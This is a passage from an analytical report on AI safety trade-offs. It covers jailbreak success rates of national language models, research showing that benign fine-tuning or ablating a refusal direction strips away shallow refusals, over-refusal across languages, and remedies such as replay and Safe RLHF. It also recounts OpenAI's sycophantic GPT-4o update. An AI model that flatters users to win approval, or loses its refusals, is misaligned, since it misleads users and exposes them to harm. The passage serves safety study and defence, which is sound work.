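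The Nordic model was built from Meta's plain version of Llama 3, which AI Sweden names as the starting point in its listing for *Llama-3-8B-q8-gguf*, a compressed copy of its own base model. According to the description reposted in QuantFactory's *AI-Sweden-Llama-3-8B-GGUF*, AI Sweden continued the pre-training on 227 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. The instruction-following model came from this Nordic base. In a reply to markoarnauto in *Checkpoint preview*, AI Sweden staff wrote that their next versions were on hold until the base model finished training. Meta's Instruct model and the Nordic model were therefore built separately from the same plain version, and the Nordic model never had the refusals that it supposedly lost. AI Sweden omitted safety training, like the university in the earlier thought experiment.

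Typhoon is harder to classify. In *Llama-3-Typhoon-1.5X-8B-instruct*, Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024) merged two finished models, their own Typhoon 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. They used task arithmetic, which adds together, in chosen proportions, the changes that training made to each model's internal numbers. They gave Typhoon a larger share in the network's upper layers, which they found matter most for accurate Thai. Their aim was to combine Typhoon's Thai with what they call the "human alignment performance" of Llama 3 Instruct.

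The merge may have weakened Meta's refusals, much as fine-tuning can. The merged model is less safe than Llama 3 Instruct, but it could be safer than Typhoon 1.5, because the merge added a parent with safety training. According to its model card, *Llama-3-Typhoon-1.5-8B* is based on Llama3-8B, but the card gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether Typhoon already had some of Meta's refusals. Running the same 750 prompts on Typhoon 1.5 would show whether the merged model is safer, but Chae and colleagues did not test Typhoon 1.5.

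On the merged model's card, the developers report scores for Thai exams, general knowledge, conversation and following instructions, but none for safety. Even their test of "human alignment" concerns whether answers are clear and logical. Because the published evaluation did not measure refusal, the merge could have weakened it without changing any reported score.

### Priorities or money

A small budget could also explain these results, even if nobody preferred culture to safety. AI Sweden's instruction training took 12 hours on eight nodes of a Finnish supercomputer, which it accessed through an EU-funded project. AI Sweden offers no technical support for its models and tells organisations that use them to add any guardrails they need. Typhoon's developers call their model experimental and ask others to assess the risks. Both developers openly leave the safety work to others, although neither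 can be sure that anyone will do it. Both developers' documents concern models from 2024, so they don't show what the developers publish about newer ones.

The two explanations predict different results. In Wang and Huang's model, the budget determines how much effort there is and the rewards determine how it is divided. A team with few resources but balanced priorities should do badly at everything, while a team that sacrifices safety for culture should at least improve on culture. The Nordic model did badly on both safety and culture, which looks more like a shortage of money, data or skill. Typhoon gained fluency but not knowledge, so it fits the crowding-out explanation somewhat better. Neither result is decisive, because a team can put a lot of effort into a goal and still miss it.

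Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Anyone could download Llama 3 Instruct as easily as the plain version. The Norwegian model NB-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from Meta's newer Instruct model, and its *Model Card* describes further, "fairly basic" training on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A small project can therefore include some safety-related training, whether or not it works. Wealthier developers didn't reliably do better either. Qwen2-72B and Mistral-123B both gave harmful answers to more than half of the attacks.

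Chae and colleagues found that several national models were easy to jailbreak, which matters to users whatever the cause. They studied finished models and didn't collect information about budgets, staffing or decisions, at least one of which researchers would need to show that a team chose culture over safety.

### Models that look safe because they cannot answer

A low attack success rate can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish refusals from nonsense. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a test of 27 national models and 10 models from leading international developers. It uses 450 attacks for each of ten countries, written in the national language and about local harms. A Korean example concerns fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many tenants pay. An AI judge sorted the responses into harmful answers (including partial help), refusals,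 and irrelevant or incoherent replies. The judge agreed with human raters 82.9% of the time.

| National model | Harmful answer | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| SOLAR-100B (South Korea) | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B (South Korea) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

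Param2-17B, from the BharatGen project, refused only about 3 attacks in 100 and failed to engage with most of the rest, so its having a lower attack success rate than Sarvam-105B does not show that it is safer. Seven of the 27 national models had an attack success rate below 35%, and four of those produced more nonsense than refusals. Across all 27, models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant ones (r = −0.81), partly because no response can count as both.

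Protection of this kind is unlikely to last. As a developer improves a model's command of the language, some of its nonsense will probably turn into answers, and without safety training many of those answers will be harmful. The attack success rate would then rise from one version to the next even though the model refused as often as before. A developer who recorded only that rate would see a safety regression, when the real problem was missing safety training that the model's weak language skills had hidden. Counting refusals separately would reveal that problem earlier.

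Choi and colleagues also found that national models were not always less safe than global ones. In Hindi, Sarvam-105B gave harmful answers to 34.7% of attacks, compared with 36.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 1.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Korean, EXAONE-236B was level with GPT-5.4. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers to 92.0% of the attacks on average, although the company's earlier Llama 3 had resisted Chae and colleagues' attacks well. The exact order should be treated with some caution because Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on one of three older OpenAI and Google models, which may put those companies' newer models at a disadvantage.

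The national models again fell short on culture. Choi and colleagues gave each model 100 everyday requests per country that contained an unmentioned cultural problem, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. Most national models noticed fewer than 15% of the problems. EXAONE-236B did best among them, with 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 89% of the Korean problems.

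Developers don't appear to have to choose between a model that notices cultural problems and one that resists attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 72.7% of the cultural problems across the ten countries and gave harmful answers to only 5.9% of the attacks. Among the ten international models, those that resisted attacks better also tended to notice more cultural problems, but three models with downloadable weights account for most of this pattern. The other seven showed no clear relationship in either direction.

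### When safety training works against local users

Some researchers make nearly the opposite complaint, that safety training makes models worse for people outside the English-speaking world. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions concern subjects that safety training often targets, including gay rights, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions on topics such as the importance of family. The gap was largest, at 37.6 percentage points, for ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic.

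To find out whether the models lacked the knowledge or withheld it, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probability that a model gave to each permitted answer at the moment it refused. They compared the average of those answers with the average in the survey, using the score

1 − |model's answer − survey average| / range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 4, a model that predicts 2.1 when the survey average is 3.0 scores 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70. On the sensitive questions, the withheld answers scored 0.718 and the answers the models gave scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks accurate knowledge without erasing it.

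The difference is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The average difference disappeared when they widened the set to 222 sensitive questions, and the questions that models refuse may be easier to predict. Changing the model directly gives better evidence. When Zahraei and colleagues removed an internal signal associated with refusal, the model gave the answer it had already encoded. In one family of models, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7% over successive stages of training, while the accuracy of the remaining answers did not fall.

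Blocked knowledge explains only part of the problem. On 9 of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but got the local view wrong. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region will correct this, which is a good argument for sovereign models but a much weaker one for leaving out safety training. A developer can let a model report what most Algerians think about divorce and still have it refuse to explain how to build a bomb. GPT-5 showed almost no extra refusals on the sensitive questions and had the highest accuracy in the study.

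Ordinary usefulness also suffers. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models with copies whose internal signal for refusal they had removed. They used harmless requests that sound dangerous, in English and translated into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair, and the "safety cost" in a language is the share of pairs won by the altered copy. Subtracting the English figure from another language's figure gives the extra safety cost for speakers of that language.

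In most cases, speakers of other languages lost more usefulness than English speakers, often for weaker protection against harmful answers. Even Chinese speakers, who got about as much protection as English speakers, usually lost more usefulness. Outright refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models often answered but gave less practical detail. A serious alternative explanation is that removing refusals affects a model's general ability differently in each language. Yoon and colleagues tried to rule this out by running separate tests on ordinary tasks and repeating the safety training on matched models.

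Here the roles of the two goals are reversed, with safety measured and usefulness in the local language unmeasured. A developer that judges its safety training by refusals in English can make a model less useful in Thai without noticing. A national developer that starts from such a model inherits the problem, so it has a legitimate reason to redo the safety training for its own language and users. Omitting safety training avoids the loss of usefulness but also gives up the protection.

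## Language coverage as the goal, and how fine-tuning weakens safety training

A developer can take a model that refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it on only harmless examples to teach it Portuguese, and end up with a model that answers many of the requests it used to refuse. This loss is a side effect of the fine-tuning, not the result of a decision that Portuguese mattered more than safety. Researchers can establish the cause much better here than outsiders could for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because they can compare a model with a copy that differs only in the extra training.

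### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly pair ordinary instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct does the same for questions about images. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

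| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The fine-tuned models still did ordinary tasks well, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals, so a test limited to a few topics could miss most of the damage. Screening the training data would not have helped, since it contained nothing harmful to remove.

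Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or there might be a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. So a model that has learned little more than how to open a refusal can look safe. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, models with safety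 training continued it more than half the time.

A protection this shallow should be easy to remove. In the same study, just six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the opening tokens of its answers. Because those examples were harmful, this is only indirect evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. But a model fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data also learns to start every answer by complying.

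In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a request is harmful. They then applied that probe, unchanged, to the model's fine-tuned versions.

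The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the user's request in every version, even one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The versions differed slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, where the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in those whose refusals had weakened. This counts against the simplest form of the forgetting explanation, because the information that a request is harmful is still in the model but has less effect on how the answer starts. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

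The type of training data made a large difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of the main runs that used it, while mathematical word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks. Those runs used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the network and training a small addition to it. When Cao and colleagues trained the whole network instead, the model complied with 53.5% to 84.4% of harmful requests.

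This is a problem for language projects, because developers need general instructions to make a model conversational in a new language. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26, so a good result from one run is weak evidence about the next.

### The same data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the language of the training data matters. They produced 1,000 harmless English instructions with answers and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to train two sizes each of Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on each language separately, with three random seeds and for one or three passes over the data. They tested 357 models,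 including the original models and some extra runs with other settings.

The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Each model received the requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on. The table shows the share of requests that the smallest models complied with before and after one pass.

| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
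|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
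| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After training on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi, so a safety test in only one language can be misleading.

The largest relative increase was in a bigger model, Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese as before. Training the same model on English barely changed its compliance in English, and training it on other languages generally made it stricter in English, so a developer who tested only in English could have recorded an improvement. The fourfold figure may exaggerate the problem, since models usually start from lower compliance in other languages than in English, but the smaller Gemma's rise from 17.7% to 60.3% is serious.

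These are small models, and the main runs used unusually strong training settings. Gentler settings reduced some of the changes but did not remove them. The smaller Gemma's compliance in Portuguese still rose to 42.5%. In a smaller check on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama again became more compliant in English and the Qwen models less so.

The Qwen result seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on general instructions made Qwen3 models of the same sizes much more compliant with harmful requests. The two teams used different training data and different harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of the English SORRY-Bench requests, whereas the Qwen models in the other study started between 0.7% and 3.1%. Whether fine-tuning appears to help or hurt safety may therefore depend on which requests the testers choose.

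### Capability scores do not reveal the loss

Hawkins and colleagues used TinyMMLU, a short version of a widely used general knowledge exam, to check whether the changes in safety simply reflected changes in the models' overall ability. Exam scores and harmful compliance rose together in Gemma-3-1B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In the remaining three models, compliance generally fell while scores rose or held steady.

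A team tracking only capability scores therefore couldn't tell whether safety had improved or worsened. Gemma-3-1B is a partial exception because its capability and safety scores were related, but the team would have seen capability improve as the model became less safe. The model's willingness to answer harmless requests also hardly changed, so measuring that would not have revealed the decline in safety.

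Qwen3-0.6B failed differently. It answered fewer of both harmless and harmful requests, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the model generally.

### Too much compliance or too much refusal

Hawkins and colleagues investigated why the same fine-tuning made one model less cautious and another more cautious. They compared each model's average internal state for 44 harmful prompts with its average for 44 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction inside the network that separates the two kinds of prompt. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted this direction.

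English training usually caused a larger shift than training in other languages, but often changed the model's behaviour least. The smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance in the two Llama models, while small shifts went with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift disturbs the boundary between harmful and harmless requests without rebuilding it. In their account, the model becomes uncertain and reverts to a default, which is to comply in Llama and to refuse in the other two models. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. There are only nine languages per model, so English alone could account for much of the pattern. The other two models showed no consistent relationship, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the defaults differ. Nobody can yet reliably predict the direction of the change, so developers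 have to measure it.

### Languages supported and languages tested

Developers add languages faster than anyone tests safety in them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 300 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English-only safety papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Some of that increase reflects growth in the whole field, but even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared only about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

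The developers' own reports show a similar gap. Twenty-four of the highly ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, had a technical report. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers may do work that they don't report, so the real gap may be smaller.

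Even in a multilingual test, reporting only the average can hide a failure in one language. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores for several older models in ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the highest average, at 85.6, but scored 62.6 in its worst language, while Google's PaLM 2 scored 70.1 in its worst. A developer trying to protect the worst-served users would therefore pick PaLM 2, despite ChatGPT's higher average.

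The gap is widest for languages with little digital text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found few safety benchmarks for African languages. Many benchmarks for other languages are translated from English, which can lose the harmful meaning of a request and leave out local dangers. One study in the review found that a model replying in Hausa, a West African language, recommended toxic local products as safe. Another found that fine-tuning on new or invented languages can weaken safety even when all the data is harmless.

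Some projects that add languages acknowledge the problem without solving it. *BYOL* (2026) describes a way to adapt models to languages with little data, using merging to preserve behaviour learned in English. The paper concedes that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages and leaves safety data for the new languages to future work. The Thai model Typhoon, also made by merging, raised a similar doubt.

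### Mixing safety examples into the training data

The simplest remedy is to include harmful requests paired with refusals in the fine-tuning data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues added such examples to the Alpaca dataset before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The last three rates differ by at most eight of the 330 test requests, so quadrupling the safety data brought no clear benefit. None of the mixtures came close to the original model's 5.5%. The researchers think this is because imitating a few refusals is weaker training than the reinforcement learning that produced the original protection.

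Safety examples can also make a model refuse too much. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to harmless wording in the examples. For example, if many of the refused requests begin "Give me step-by-step instructions", a model may learn to refuse harmless requests that begin the same way. Their method accounts for these triggers when choosing training data, and it gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

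A more refined method stores the original model's behaviour along with the examples. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested dark experience replay, which records the scores that the safety-trained model gave to possible next tokens. During fine-tuning, the new model is penalised when its scores on the stored requests drift from the recorded ones. This encourages it to preserve both the refusal and how strongly the original model preferred it. Across three tasks and three families of small models, dark experience replay gave the best balance of safety and usefulness among the methods they compared.

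Replay requires the original safety examples, or good substitutes, and extra computation on every run. The three tasks were mathematics, sentiment classification and coding, so the result is weak evidence about learning a new language. If all the stored requests are in English, the penalty constrains behaviour in Hausa only as far as the model handles the two languages alike.

### Limiting how far the model moves

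Another approach restricts changes to the network. In elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, training minimises

task error + (*k*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is one of the network's adjustable numbers, θᵢ* is its value after safety training, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much safe behaviour depends on it. The constant *k* sets the strength of the penalty. The more a number matters for safety, the larger the penalty for changing it. If *k* is too high, the model can't learn the new task well, and if it is too low, the refusals weaken. *F*ᵢ is calculated from particular safety examples, so it reflects only the behaviour those examples cover.

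How far fine-tuning shifts a model's internal states is a poor guide to safety, however. English training shifted them furthest and often changed behaviour least. A more targeted limit may work better. Qi and colleagues (2024) propose limiting how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where refusals seem most fragile. This made models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They also train models beforehand on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the protection extends past the first few tokens. Neither technique adds refusals in a language where the model never had them.

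### Safety data in the local language

For such a language, a developer needs new safety data. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 10,000 examples machine-translated from English into Hausa, 3,000 of which people then corrected. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either the corrected examples or the full set. In some versions they added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and used Google's Gemini to judge the responses.

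| Training | Judged safe on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of Hausa on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| Corrected examples, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| All examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| All examples, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The perfect safety scores are misleading because the untrained model, like India's Param2-17B, mostly failed to give a relevant, coherent answer. Training on the corrected examples improved its Hausa but made it refuse four in ten harmless prompts. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations improved its Hausa further and reduced these refusals, which suggests that variety can compensate for some errors.

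Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO makes refusals more precise but reduces fluency. But both DPO versions scored almost exactly the same as the untrained model and gave very similar sample answers. A simpler explanation is that DPO undid most of the earlier training. The study's helpfulness scores can't be used to decide between these explanations, because they are lower than is possible given its own definitions and false refusal rates.

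Local data is slow and expensive to correct, and translation limits what a model can learn from it. The researchers replaced some Western scenarios with local ones, but they acknowledge that the data may still underrepresent dangers specific to Hausa speakers.

### Setting a limit on harm

All these remedies leave open how much safety to trade for progress on the headline goal. Constrained training answers that by fixing a limit on harm before training starts. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two separate models to judge answers. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores harm. Let *R* be the average reward of the answers that a language model gives, *C* their average harm cost, and *d* the highest acceptable cost. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem, training should

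maximise *R*, subject to *C* ≤ *d*.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a single number, so the method turns the limit into a price on harm. With a multiplier μ that is never negative, define

*L* = *R* − μ(*C* − *d*).

Suppose μ always takes the value that minimizes *L*. If *C* is above *d*, the bracket is positive, and raising μ lowers *L* without bound. If *C* is at or below *d*, *L* is lowest when μ is zero, which leaves *L* = *R*. The language model that has the highest *L* under this μ is therefore the one with the highest reward among all models that keep *C* at or below *d*, which is the solution to the original problem.

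In practice, training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the language model to increase *L* while μ stays fixed, and then it adjusts μ:

new μ = max(0, μ + η(*C* − *d*)),

where η sets the size of the step. The price rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier instead, so that it always remains positive.

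The usual alternative is a weighted sum, *R* − *wC*, with a fixed weight *w*. For example, suppose *x* is a model's readiness to comply with requests, with *C* = *x*, *d* = 4 and *R* = 20*x* − *x*². With *w* = 12, the weighted sum is highest at *x* = 4, which is the limit. Now suppose new language data makes compliance more rewarding, so *R* = 30*x* − *x*², or less rewarding, so *R* = 14*x* − *x*².

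| Reward | Fixed weight of 12: harm | Fixed weight of 12: reward | Limit of 4: final μ | Limit of 4: harm | Limit of 4: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20*x* − *x*² | 4 | 64 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| 30*x* − *x*² | 9 | 189 | 22 | 4 | 104 |
| 14*x* − *x*² | 1 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 40 |

When compliance becomes more rewarding, the fixed weight lets harm rise to more than twice the limit. With a step size of 1, the multiplier rises from 12 to 17, 19.5 and then 20.75, halving the excess harm at each step as it approaches 22. When compliance becomes less rewarding, the fixed weight makes the model needlessly cautious. In every row, a team could have reached the limit with a fixed weight, but only if it had known the right weight in advance.

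Dai and colleagues ran this comparison on a real model, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights reduced either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adaptive multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the model as more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because from the second round researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

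Judging the two qualities separately also improved agreement among annotators, who agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to combine both in one judgment. But collecting two sets of judgments in every round is expensive. The method also allows as much harm as the limit permits, as the last row of the example shows, so a loose limit gives little protection. And the limit applies only during training that includes it, so later fine-tuning by a customer can still weaken the model's safety.

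### Harms that the cost model misses

The average harm cost can stay below the limit while one group of users gets very little protection. Suppose that 2% of conversations are in Hausa, and that the average harm cost is 60 in Hausa and 2 in all other languages. The overall average is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 60 = 3.16, which is below the limit of 4. Newer methods replace the average with stricter conditions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires high confidence that the model meets the limit and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. A developer could also set a separate limit and multiplier for each language, which would reveal the high harm cost in Hausa.

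All of these versions still depend on the cost model. The one Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds covered 14 categories of harm and correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe. If a cost model can't recognise a harmful answer in Hausa, that answer adds nothing to *C*, and no value of μ will discourage it. The harm is then like an attribute omitted from the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Refusals learned in other languages may carry over, but studies reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that they do so least reliably in the languages with the least training data.

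Building a cost model from local data helps only with the harms its makers include. For the Hausa dataset, Lemofouet and colleagues dropped four of the English original's categories, including privacy violations and white-collar crime, because they considered them irrelevant to Hausa speakers. A cost model trained on that dataset would have no examples showing that helping someone expose a neighbour's private messages is harmful.

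## User approval and time spent as the goal: ChatGPT and Grok

Teaching a model Portuguese can weaken its refusals by accident. Training a model to please its users carries a more direct risk, because flattery and false reassurance can win approval. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI, which had no release test for sycophancy, released a strikingly sycophantic version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a push to keep people using the chatbot Grok preceded the spread of large numbers of sexualised images of real people, a danger staff had repeatedly warned about.

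### How user approval entered ChatGPT's training

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in early 2023 the company hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because researchers had until then cared about whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

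OpenAI also used user approval as training data. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes a method that staff called local user preference optimisation, or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o, then the default model, on users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did not get appreciably better at science or reasoning on internal tests, but use of ChatGPT rose by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

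OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in the April update. OpenAI usually develops and tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in a single model. This time the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

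It is easy to see how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

Raising the weight of the thumbs signal to 0.25, and lowering the other weight to 0.75, cuts the honest answer's lead to 0.25. Suppose that the memory change and the fresher data each cut it by another 0.15. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.25, and any two leave it ahead by 0.1. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI wasn't measuring this margin, so testing the changes one at a time would not have shown it shrinking.

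The numbers are invented. OpenAI called its own account an early assessment and has not published a comparison of versions with and without each change. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model had learned too heavily from exchanges that users liked. These explanations agree, but they all come from inside OpenAI.

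### Why version HH went out

Engineers made many candidates for the April update, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and A/B tested those with some users. Four employees said a version called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and came back more often each day.

The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it pushed too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

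| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, which could block a release | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | Users liked it and returned more |
| Hands-on testing | Tone, judgement, feel | Some testers thought it felt off |
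| Sycophancy test | | None in the release process |

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says in its post-mortem that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the decision-makers had access to a specific objection, not just vague unease. Either way, OpenAI concedes that it launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision.

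Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it, researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. None of this work was part of OpenAI's release process. Adding a sycophancy test might not have been enough, because OpenAI already tested for hallucination and deception but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

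As far as anyone knows, the A/B test was accurate and users did prefer HH. Their preference made things worse, because the headline goal affected the outcome twice, first in training and again in the choice between candidates. If candidates differ in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, a company that picks the one users prefer will tend to pick a more flattering one, even if nobody trained on thumbs-up ratings.

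### The rollback and the version behind it

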